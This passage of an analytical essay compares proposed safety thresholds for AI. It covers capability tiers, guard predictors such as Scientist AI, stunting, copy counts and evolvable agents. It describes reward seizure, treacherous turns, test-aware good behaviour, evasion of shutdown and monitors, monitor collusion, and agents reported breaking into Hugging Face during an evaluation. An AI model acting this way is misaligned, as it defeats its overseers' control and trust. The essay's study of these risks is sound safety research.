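The ban in the last row would stand until countries agreed to lift it, and it has the same weaknesses as compute thresholds. By Aguirre's examples, RT-1 includes OpenAI's GPT-4, which is strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is strong only in intelligence. MuZero, a game-playing program that is strong in both, belongs in RT-2. The models that completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack without human help would be hard to exclude from RT-3.

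Aguirre would also make developers of RT-3 systems liable for any harm they cause, even without negligence. A developer could escape that liability with an approved safety case showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive. This is close to the threshold claim, with three separate ways to qualify, but Aguirre does not say that such systems are harmless. He compares a tool with a chainsaw, which can badly injure someone but has no goals of its own, and a full agent with a pet tiger.

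Whether low autonomy is enough to keep a system safe depends on how the three properties combine. If danger requires each of them to pass a fixed level, a system with low autonomy stays safe however intelligent it becomes. If danger instead rises with the product of autonomy and intelligence, a tenfold rise in intelligence, on whatever scale applies, cancels the benefit of cutting autonomy to a tenth. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Aguirre's tiers allow for both possibilities, since they require a safety case and an audit even for a system with only two of the properties.

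### Why planning far ahead matters

In *Science* in 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell focused on a narrower class of systems: long-term planning agents, especially those that developers train by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn as much reward as possible. If people can withhold the reward, a capable enough agent has an incentive to take control of it.

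A calculation with invented numbers shows why the planning horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns one point on each day that its overseers approve of its work, and they approve on 90% of days. It could instead seize control of the scoring, which would earn nothing for 100 days and then one point every day. Over a horizon of H days, honest work earns 0.9H points and a successful seizure earns H − 100. Seizing control earns more only if H is greater than 1,000, so an agent that plans a week ahead has no reason to do it.

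Capability matters as well. If the attempt succeeds with probability q and a failed attempt earns nothing, it pays only when

q(H − 100) > 0.9H

No horizon is long enough to satisfy this unless q is above 90%. An agent whose rebellion would probably fail therefore does best by behaving well until it becomes strong enough to rebel, even if its goal never changes. Real agents do not calculate so precisely, but this is one way Bostrom's treacherous turn could happen.

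Cohen and his co-authors concluded that safety tests on a sufficiently capable planner are either dangerous or uninformative. If testers give the agent a real chance to escape their control, the test itself may cause the disaster. If they give it no such chance and the agent can tell, it will behave well regardless of how it would behave elsewhere. They proposed banning the development of such agents and controlling the resources needed to build them.

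The first half of the dilemma now has a real example. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. The intrusion did real damage outside the test, though it was not an attempt to gain power over humanity.

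The dilemma does not apply to an agent too weak to escape or recognise a test. But a regulator applying the ban has to determine which agents are "sufficiently capable" without relying on their behaviour.

### A predictor with no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building Scientist AI, a highly capable system that is not an agent. They describe three "pillars" of agency: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may have goals and plenty of intelligence but can hardly act on the world. They argue that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing one would deal with most of the risk. They would remove goals and also restrict affordances, because agency comes in degrees and they want a second safeguard in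 case the first fails.

In this view, a goal is a preference for one state of the world over another. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, though it would acquire one if its designers counted errors about cats twice as heavily as errors about dogs. Today's language models learn by imitating people, who have goals, and then by producing answers that people like. The long-term plan is therefore to train Scientist AI from scratch by a different method.

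The proposed system has two parts. A world model suggests theories that could explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions. If D is the data, T a theory, X a question and Y a possible answer, the ideal output is

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

where the sum runs over all theories. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short, with each additional bit of length halving its starting weight. Ten extra bits divide that weight by 1,024, which is one reason why Bengio and colleagues expect theories that contain hidden agendas to lose out. Since nobody can add up all possible theories, a neural network would approximate the result.

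The system also has to distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". A language model trained on a thousand confident claims about a miracle cure may repeat them. Scientist AI would treat the claims as facts about what people wrote, and would treat the cure's effectiveness and advertising as two possible explanations of why they wrote it.

### How Scientist AI would veto an action

Scientist AI could guard another system, even one that is an agent. Suppose an agent runs a town's water supply under a rule that it must not put residents at risk, and it proposes to shut down a pumping station to update its software. The guard first identifies plausible readings of the rule, which may differ on whether an hour of low pressure counts as a risk. It then estimates the probability that the shutdown would violate at least one of them. If that probability is above a limit set beforehand, the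 guard blocks the shutdown, and the agent has to do something safer or ask a person.

Averaging over theories can change the guard's decision at the second step. Suppose the guard gives 90% weight to the theory that another station would take over, which puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, and 10% to the theory that both stations depend on the same controller, which puts it at 30%. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, so a guard with a limit of 1% would refuse. A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 0.1% and approve.

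Sometimes it is also dangerous to do nothing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, have the guard compare the two options. If p is the estimated chance of harm when it releases an output and q the chance when it withholds it, the guard withholds the output when

log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)] > α

for a chosen limit α. If leaving the old software in place carried a 5% chance of harm, the pumping station's shutdown at 3.1% would pass.

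The limit must be very strict for an agent that takes many actions, because small risks add up, and a strict guard will block many harmless actions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable for some policies on what a language model may output. If no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof does not show how often a guard would make mistakes in practice.

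According to the 2025 proposal, the guard must also be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, or the agent may find a way around it. The guard would then be one of the most capable systems in the world, and its safety would depend entirely on its lack of goals.

### Whether the predictor would stay without goals

Simple predictive programs already give some reason for concern. Chan and colleagues point out that an algorithm that predicts what users like can, under some kinds of training, shift the users' interests instead of improving its predictions. Training that rewards a system for what happens after people see its predictions produces this goal without anyone programming it.

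The 2026 paper's main safeguard is to cut this connection. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happened as a result of its answers could influence that training run. They could not even choose between two versions by seeing which did better after release. The paper then argues that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, since serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of false reassurances over many questions. Its central bound is

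P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If the predictors that random initialization would produce are grouped by how well they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured R or C for a real system. The paper argues that both should be small and sets out requirements for preparing the data, but it doesn't supply a finished algorithm.

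LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. The argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. In the water example, the guard could mistakenly approve the shutdown if nothing in its data indicated that the two stations shared a controller. Canada and Germany awarded LawZero C$300 million in September 2026, so the idea will get a serious trial.

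### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if a tool AI is safe, its users may want to turn it into an agent. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued this in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly on the grounds that agents are faster. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve each step of a 1,000-step job, the approvals alone take more than eight hours, and a competitor who lets the system act without approval will finish first.

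He also argued that agents learn better, because a system that chooses its data, its experiments or how to use its computing time can improve faster than one that takes whatever it is given. Agents might therefore be better than tools even at answering questions, in which case insisting on a tool would mean accepting worse answers as well as slower work.

Events have supported the claim about speed. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Bengio himself called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". Three years earlier, Chan and colleagues had noted strong economic and military incentives to build agents.

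Aguirre replies that people would lose surprisingly little by waiting. There are already human nuclear physicists, he says, and better tools would help them do better physics. If some benefit needs a full agent, people can still have it later, once someone knows how to build one safely. That may well be right for humanity as a whole, but a company that waits while its rivals do not may go out of business. He proposes to solve this with laws, including international agreements, so his position depends on governments being able to enforce them.

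When Rob Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours* told Bengio that the world is demanding agents, Bengio replied that a predictor could first guard the agents companies already have. The next step in his programme is to design an agent using the same principles, and LawZero confirms that it is now working on such extensions. This is a sensible response to the market, but it gives up much of the original claim that the system is safe because it has no goals. People would instead rely on the agent having good goals or on the guard catching bad ones.

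The 2025 proposal would let a predictor help choose the data it learns from. It would suggest experiments for people to carry out, and would be more likely to suggest those expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct by a larger amount. This would give a tool some of the advantage that Branwen attributes only to agents, but nobody knows whether the tool would match them. As of 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on small theories in particular fields.

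### Putting a predictor in a loop

A user may be able to build an agent from a predictor without waiting for a company to make one. The user can ask the predictor what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, have a short program carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. The predictor stores nothing between questions, but the program keeps the goal and a record of what has happened. The combined system pursues the goal even if every answer is an honest prediction.

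Bengio and his co-authors describe this route themselves and say that someone could take it by accident. Auto-GPT, a program from 2023, had already put a language model in such a loop. Bengio cites it in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* as evidence that people can turn models with little or no agency into systems that pursue goals.

The proposed defence is a second copy of Scientist AI that checks the questions and answers and refuses the dangerous ones. This can work while the developer controls all access to the predictor, but someone who steals or downloads the model can leave out the second copy. The 2025 paper acknowledges that technical measures have to be combined with security, law and treaties.

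The loop also changes what a measure of agency should measure. A regulator needs to know how agentic a system could become after cheap modifications, as well as how agentic it is now. If W is the set of modifications that an ordinary user could afford, and A measures agency, the relevant quantity for a model m is

A*(m) = max A(w(m)), over all w in W

In his definitions, Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and as passive only if it would remain passive under modest modification. People used Auto-GPT to run GPT-4 in a loop, but he still lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, presumably because the loop did not work very well.

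That fits the chain argument, but a program that calls an excellent predictor in a loop might complete most of a long plan. A capable predictor therefore has a low A* only if someone controls how people use it, even though it has no goals at present.

Predictions can also change the world without any loop. Suppose depositors trust a system's forecasts of whether their bank will fail. If it forecasts a 2% chance, they leave their money in and the true chance is 2%. If it forecasts 95%, they rush to withdraw and the true chance becomes 95%. Either forecast would be accurate, so the one the system gives largely determines whether the bank fails. One proposed remedy is to ask for the probability on the assumption that nobody will see the answer. But a customer deciding whether to withdraw her savings needs a forecast that accounts for other customers seeing it. For such cases, the 2026 paper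 proposes using separate code to choose among the self-consistent forecasts by criteria that people can inspect.

### Tools without goals in human hands

In 2022, researchers at a small American drug-discovery company reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had used one of their models to search for toxic molecules. The model normally helped to find medicines and steered away from toxic molecules. Within hours of the change, it had generated thousands of toxic candidates, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them. The model could not have planned an attack and had no concept of a weapon.

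Models trained on proteins raise a similar problem. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, argue that models built to help with vaccines and treatments could also help someone who intends harm and reduce the expertise that person needs. They rank combinations of AI and laboratory work on five levels. On their scale, basic prediction carries low to moderate risk and design for a chosen function carries high risk. The top level is automated laboratories in which software proposes designs, robots make and test them, and the results guide the next round with little human oversight.

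Their ranking partly supports the view that agency matters. The risk is greatest where people let the system act directly on the world and make a long series of decisions, two of the characteristics that Chan and colleagues list. But the risk is already high at a level where the model only produces designs for a person to use.

Defenders can fairly say that they never claimed to prevent misuse, and an argument about loss of control can reasonably leave it out. Bengio told Fortune that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has appointed a board to help with decisions about this risk. But the threshold claim covers every realistic use, including use by people with bad goals.

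They can also point out that a user with a weapon design still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to build it, and may fail or get caught at any stage. This is the chain argument again, and it works as long as the model does not also help with the hard steps. The remaining steps protect society much better from an amateur than from a trained team with a laboratory.

A guard that refuses dangerous requests would also help, but dangerous requests are hard to identify in biology. Wang and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do, and that finding out usually means making it, which is hazardous if the protein is harmful. A guard that refused whenever it was unsure would therefore block a lot of ordinary medical research.

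Under Aguirre's tiers, the developer of a model like AlphaFold would face no requirements before training, because the model is strong in only one of his three properties. The rules for deployment would depend on the model's risks and uses. If the developer then lets anyone download the model, the assessment of those risks and uses has to be right before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

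## The view that a human-level system is safe without self-modification, self-replication or coordination

Companies want AI systems that can do a person's whole job, so few would accept a strict limit on capability or agency. On a more permissive view, they could safely build a human-level system if it cannot modify itself, copy itself or coordinate with other systems.

The case for this view starts from the millions of human-level minds that every society already contains. Some are clever and malicious, and society copes with them through locks, audits, police and courts. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people trust their neighbours because of shared institutions like these, not because they are sure their neighbours have the same values. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a discussion guide to part of Bostrom's book, Hanson thinks that bringing AIs into the same institutions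 matters more than giving them the right values.

On this view, a human-level artificial mind should be no harder to contain than a person. It may even be easier, because it needs electricity. Brian Clegg suggested in his review of Bostrom's book that people could shut down the power station if they had to. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in his own review, doubted that even a superintelligent AI could "easily resist and outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied, in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, that Bostrom's claims were weaker than the one Davis disputed. Davis's doubt is more convincing when applied to a system no cleverer than one person.

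The comparison with humans depends on human limits, though. People can't double their own intelligence, make a thousand trained adult copies of themselves overnight, or count on a thousand strangers to share their exact goals. A program might be able to do all three, so the argument applies only to programs that can't do these things.

### What each missing ability would block

Without self-modification, a human-level system should stay at human level. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same series of guides, divides Bostrom's takeover scenario into four phases. In the first, researchers build a system that becomes increasingly helpful at improving itself. In the second, the system drives most of its own improvement, and its intelligence explodes. In the third, it makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be nice, and in the fourth, it carries out the plan openly. A system that cannot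 modify itself never completes the second phase, so it would have to attempt a takeover with roughly human abilities.

Some writers doubt that self-improvement is as dangerous as often claimed. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the prediction of a rapid rise far above human intelligence rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system it would create, much as people do. If either is right, forbidding self-modification reduces the total risk less than it seems to. Salib concludes that regulators should pay more attention to the other risks.

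A system that cannot copy itself stays where its operator put it, but a self-replicating system would be hard to switch off. Suppose the authorities have a 90% chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. They would find all 10 copies about 35% of the time, and all 100 copies about 0.003% of the time.

Coordination would let many systems of ordinary ability achieve what none of them could alone. Bostrom calls the extreme case "collective superintelligence", in which a large number of smaller intellects together far outperform any existing system in many fields. Coordination also threatens the common practice of supervising one AI system by having another check its work, because the checker might cover for it.

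These conditions restrict only what the system itself does. Its operator can still start more copies, train a better version, or put a thousand copies to work on one project.

### Stunting and the agent that does not improve itself

Bostrom discusses *stunting*, which means limiting an AI's abilities or the information it can reach. The right amount is hard to find, because a heavily stunted system may be useless and a useful one may still be able to improve itself beyond its developers' control. Withholding information is unreliable because a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little. For example, an AI that has never seen a map might work out which country it is in from the spelling and the mains voltage in a maintenance manual.

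One reader of the discussion guide proposed stunting an AI by censoring every line of program code from its inputs and memory, so that it would never learn to program. Another replied that analysing structure is probably integral to general intelligence, and that an AI with no access to its own code could still build a stronger intelligence in its memory. Even a scheme that worked might only delay the danger, since a less careful developer could build an unrestricted system that overtakes the stunted one.

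Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described a design for an AI system that would be very powerful but would not extensively modify itself. According to Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, developers would build the system from algorithms that people understand and run it on a very large cluster of computers. They would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was trying to solve, and prevent it from extensively modifying itself. Many safety problems would then become much simpler. For example, the system would not redesign itself in a way that broke a method for reading its reasoning.

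Yudkowsky does not present this as a safe level of intelligence. His example is a system that could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, which is far beyond what any one person could do. His argument supports the idea that self-modification adds danger, but not the idea that a system without self-modification is harmless.

Yudkowsky also warns that a system may find its way around a restriction on self-modification. The writer Kevin Kelly found it reassuring that human minds cannot easily reprogram themselves, and thought an AI might need the same protection. Yudkowsky argues that people got around this limit. They could not change how their brains do arithmetic, so they built calculators. An AI that is not allowed to rewrite its own code, but writes programs as part of its job, could likewise write one to do whatever it does badly.

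A commenter on Yudkowsky's page saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design, since people already develop AI with powerful software tools and at some point human involvement will stop helping. A reply defends the distinction by arguing that ordinary neural network training, though it could be called self-improvement, does not change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. The reply also mentions Eurisko, an early program that achieved some self-improvement while its creator, Douglas Lenat, had to handle all the problems of control. By this reasoning, developers should forbid changes they don't understand. That makes sense, but it is much harder to write into a rule than a ban on self-modification.

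### Artificial stupidity

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose numerical limits on an AGI that would make it no more capable than an average person. They borrow the term "artificial stupidity" from two similar practices: adding typing errors to chatbots to make them seem human, and making video game enemies miss their first shot to give the player a chance.

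| Resource | Estimate for a person | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10¹⁵ bits | Never more than 10 Gb, and perhaps about 10 Mb |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to items in long-term storage |
| Time to process a complex image | Up to 100 milliseconds | An artificial delay |
| Time to make a choice | Rises with the uncertainty of the choice | The same rule |
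| Operations per second | At most 10¹⁷ | No more than a person, with an algorithm that does not use them better |

The storage limit is based on the size of the English Wikipedia, about 12 Gb as compressed text. An AI with room for an offline copy would always have access to that knowledge, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy regard as a kind of superintelligence.

Modern language models store learned information in their parameters, and the 10-gigabyte storage limit is a poor guide to whether they have reached human level. A model that uses two bytes per parameter reaches the limit at 5 billion parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion and would have needed about 350 gigabytes, yet hardly anyone thought it was at human level. Much smaller models have since overtaken it on many tests, so the ability that fits within a fixed storage limit grows over time, as it does with a limit on training computation.

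The delay on choices follows Hick's law, a finding from psychology:

T = a + bH

T is the time to choose, a and b are constants, and H is the uncertainty of the choice in bits. If a is zero and b is 0.15 seconds, choosing among 8 equally likely options (3 bits) takes 0.45 seconds, and choosing among 1,024 (10 bits) takes 1.5 seconds. Considering 128 times as many options takes little more than three times as long, so this rule would hardly limit an AI that compares many plans.

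The limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second has a different weakness. It is an upper estimate for the brain, and a program might do the same work with far fewer. If a human-level program needed only 10¹⁴ operations per second, a computer within the limit could run it a thousand times faster than a person thinks. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise that evolution may not have found the most efficient algorithm, so they also want developers to define the AI's structure precisely enough to show that it works more slowly than a person.

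Hardware limits are no use if the AI can buy computing power online or change its own structure. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest encrypting the AI's code or building in a rule against rewriting it. They expect that a human-level AI could not talk people into lifting the restriction, because it would lack Bostrom's "social manipulation superpowers". This is too optimistic, since ordinary swindlers regularly persuade office workers to reveal passwords or transfer money. An AI could also approach a thousand people, so even a very small chance of success with each might be enough.

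Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also give the AI some human biases. The planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long things take, should spoil any plan for a takeover. Status quo bias should make the AI prefer to leave things alone, and the spotlight effect should make it overestimate how many people are watching. But an AI with the planning fallacy might start a takeover that a better planner would recognise as hopeless, and do a lot of damage before it failed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that some biases can lead to irrational behaviour, and advise caution.

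The proponents of this approach also acknowledge wider problems with it. It assumes that AGI will come from neural networks that emulate parts of the brain. Preventing self-improvement may be very hard, and may conflict with making an AI that accepts correction. It may also be impossible to build a generally intelligent system under such heavy constraints, in which case the design could not produce a safe AGI.

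### Whether stunting could wrong the system

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if an AI system merits moral consideration, making it safe could easily wrong it. They hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests of its own.

Bradley and Saad's main example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. Her developers combine scans of thousands of volunteers, then adjust her by trial and error over the equivalent of millions of years of biological processing. For part of this time, her mental processes resemble dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think coherently, the developers secretly put her in virtual environments to see how she behaves. Bradley and Saad are writing about alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the right goals, but they acknowledge that limiting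 a system's capabilities could also mistreat it.

Artificial stupidity is especially open to this objection. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want an architecture very similar to a human brain, which makes it more plausible that the system has experiences. They would also deliberately distort its reasoning, and they suggest keeping it from knowing that people are observing it.

Defenders can reply that an AI built with human-level abilities from the start has not lost anything, just as parents do not wrong a child by failing to make her a genius. This reply is reasonable, but it does not excuse deceiving the system or damaging the memory of one that already works. The moral objection does not make a stunted system more dangerous, but it may make the restrictions less durable, because the public could come to see them as cruel and demand an end to them.

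### Human-level at what?

AI systems' abilities are much less even than a person's. Karl von Wendt (2022), in *Where are the red lines for AI?*, argues that an AI that had just reached human level at general problem-solving would already be vastly superhuman in other respects, such as memory, speed of thought and access to data.

Suppose a competent person scores 1 on every skill, and a system scores 1 on physical reasoning, 5 on programming and 100 on recall. If "human-level" means scoring at least 1 on every skill, this system only just qualifies, although its average is above 35. If it means scoring no more than 1 on any skill, the developer has to remove most of what makes the system useful.

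Von Wendt concludes that the line between harmless and dangerous systems must lie below human level in most domains. An AI that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war, even if it could not recognise images or control a robot. He considers a system that learns and changes over time more dangerous, other things being equal, than one that stays fixed after training. This supports the ban on self-modification, but he lists change over time as one factor among several, including breadth of capability, knowledge of the world and computing power.

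Measurements of current systems also show how vague the term "human-level" is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, METR had put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

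Most of these tasks involve software or similar technical work. A model with a 16-hour horizon can do some jobs that take a programmer two days, but it fails at half of them, which would be unacceptable in an employee. Leading models have uneven abilities, so a system like this is above human level at some things and below it at others. It is therefore unclear whether a rule that permits human-level systems would permit this one.

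A commenter on von Wendt's essay disagreed with him about where the danger begins. The commenter argued that an AI that predicts what a skilled human would do next, and then does it, could solve most problems at human level without posing an existential threat, because it would keep behaving like a human. The commenter acknowledged that it might become unstable if it noticed that it was not human, and thought that nobody yet had good evidence either way.

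This is a fair reason to doubt that human-level ability must be dangerous. But an AI that can imitate skilled chemists, hackers and salesmen combines abilities that hardly any one person has. Developers also train current language models to please people, so these models are not pure imitators.

### How many copies an operator could run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so anyone with enough hardware to train a human-level system can run a great many copies. The operator can make these copies even if the system cannot copy itself. The comparison with a person assumes only one system, or a few, so it does not account for this case.

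Holden Karnofsky estimated the number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ operations, and that running it would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run the system for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. The operator could spend this on 300 million copies that each run for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

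More generally, if training takes C operations, one copy needs r operations per second and the operator spends the same computation over t seconds, the number of copies running at once is

N = C/(r × t)

The result depends heavily on r. The next table keeps C at 10³⁰ and t at one year.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky's assumption) | about 317 million |
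| 10¹⁵ | about 32 million |
| 10¹⁷ (upper estimate for the brain) | about 317,000 |

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, choosing ones consistent with the system arriving early, around 2036. The report's central estimate for running the system is about ten times higher than his figure, but its central estimate for training is also higher, and he says that using both central estimates would increase the number of copies.

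Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects something similar much sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, a number that matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each instance could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow equipment or software might slow it down. A million instances working this fast would do as much work as 10 million to 100 million people.

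Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs coordinate against humanity. Without coordination, they are 300 million separate workers, and defenders of the view can say that society already copes with billions of those. But identical copies can make the same mistake at the same moment without communicating, like the ten million bank agents with a shared fault. The operator can also coordinate them. A ruler with 300 million obedient workers could divide a plan into small tasks and give one to each copy, without any copy needing to know what the others were doing.

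Cutting the power, as Clegg suggests, would also help less here. Karnofsky expects that a large population of AIs could protect itself from shutdown, for example by recruiting people to rent servers for it. Someone who agrees to do that can also copy the program, so again the system doesn't need to be able to copy itself. Even if nobody helps the AIs, a country whose offices and hospitals depend on them will be very reluctant to turn them all off.

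The ban on self-replication helps more if people run only a few human-level systems. Karnofsky describes a world where most computers don't run such AI, and a single system breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. The copies then earn money to rent space for more. A system that was unable to replicate could not start this process without human help. Researchers have begun to measure whether current models can replicate themselves.

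For the comparison with a single person to hold, a regulator would therefore have to limit the number of copies as well as the abilities of each one. Operators would have to obey the limit on copies, and testing the system cannot show whether they will.

### What single people have done

Society does not always stop individuals from doing great harm. In 1995, Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, bankrupted Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks, by hiding losses of more than £800 million. In 2015, Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew a passenger jet into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

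Neither man needed exceptional intelligence. They did so much damage because their employers had given them access to a bank's money or an aircraft's controls. An AI in the same job could do the same harm, and if a company gave the job to 10,000 copies, each one would be another chance for it to happen.

These cases still support the view in one respect. Losing one bank or one aircraft is terrible, but falls well short of tens of thousands of deaths. The individuals who have killed on a much larger scale were mostly political leaders, who depended on coordination with armies, police forces and officials that obeyed them. The ban on coordination, as defined here, covers only AI systems acting together, so a human-level AI that could not communicate with any other AI might still win human followers, as many ordinary people have done.

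### Obedient systems that displace people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how catastrophe could occur without any AI system rebelling. They argue that the economy and the state serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. If AI takes over that work, people could lose their influence even if every system does what its owner wants.

In the United States, payments for labour have stayed around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People earn money because others need their work, and companies make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI does most of the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

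Companies would have reason to replace workers with AI that is no cleverer than a person. Suppose an employee costs $30 an hour and an equally good AI costs $3. A company with 1,000 such jobs, each of 1,800 hours a year, would save nearly $50 million a year by switching. Competitors would have to follow or charge higher prices. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a job that a machine may soon do, which would speed up the change.

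States depend on people in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which has less need to keep its citizens satisfied. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replace them, a government can ignore protests it once had to take seriously. If AI also drafts and interprets laws, they could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help.

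People could lose influence over society even if AI systems never modify themselves, replicate themselves or coordinate. Developers release better versions, operators start more copies, and competition makes companies and governments adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say in how society develops. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

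Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops the obvious objection that people would notice a slide towards catastrophe and stop it. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and none that would slow it down. In their account society meets no meaningful opposition as it slides, whereas he points out that history is full of organised resistance and sudden reversals. He borrows a metaphor from a historian of military technology, who says that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

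Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's resistance to being replaced may fail because companies that profit from replacing them can spend the profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. It is hard to judge whether this spending would be enough to defeat resistance. Workers who still have jobs can strike and citizens can vote, so resistance should be most effective early on, before people lose much of their power. But they may see little reason to resist then, since the economy would be growing and services might be improving.

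Jedlička does not think resistance would make the transition safe. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect advanced AI soon. Workers might revolt against automation before most of it had happened, or governments might fall in a struggle over who controls the technology. Limiting the systems' abilities would not prevent such a conflict if people were fighting over what they expected the next systems to do.

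## The view that harm does not require intelligence: viruses, insects and other animals

The three positions above all tie large-scale harm to some mental ability, such as skill, the pursuit of goals, or human-level competence that grows or combines. Critics reply that some of the worst killers have no mind at all. They often cite the rabies virus, which has no nervous system and a genome of only about 12,000 letters. Inside Science's *How the 'King of Viruses' Makes Its Hosts Act Like Monsters* (2017) describes how infected dogs turn ferocious and spread the virus through their bites. The World Health Organization estimates that rabies kills about 59,000 people a year, a toll that Buhl and colleagues would call a catastrophe if an AI system caused it.

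### How evolution could make a simple system dangerous

The most developed version of this argument is *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution.

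Evolution requires only that things make copies of themselves, that the copies inherit differences, and that some of those differences lead to more copies. Suppose a company runs thousands of software agents that handle bookings for hotels. Each agent keeps its instructions in a file and can start new agents with an edited version of that file. In one file, an editing error makes the agent save a spare copy of itself on the hotel's server. When the company shuts down its old agents, the spare copies survive. After several shutdowns, most of the remaining agents have the error, even though none of them understands what a shutdown is.

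Whether this happens depends on whether people control the copying. In what Müller and colleagues call a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and which variants reproduce, so the hotel company could look for the error and delete every file that contains it. In an "ecosystem" scenario, variants compete in an open environment and nobody chooses which ones spread. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication in such settings reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Part of their evidence comes from experiments with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves inside a computer.

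This is why the three consider human-level intelligence "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity". Natural selection does not start or stop when a system can do a person's job. They think a more important milestone is the point at which a system is complex enough for evolution to make it more complex. This is also a threshold, and a system that cannot evolve would fall below it.

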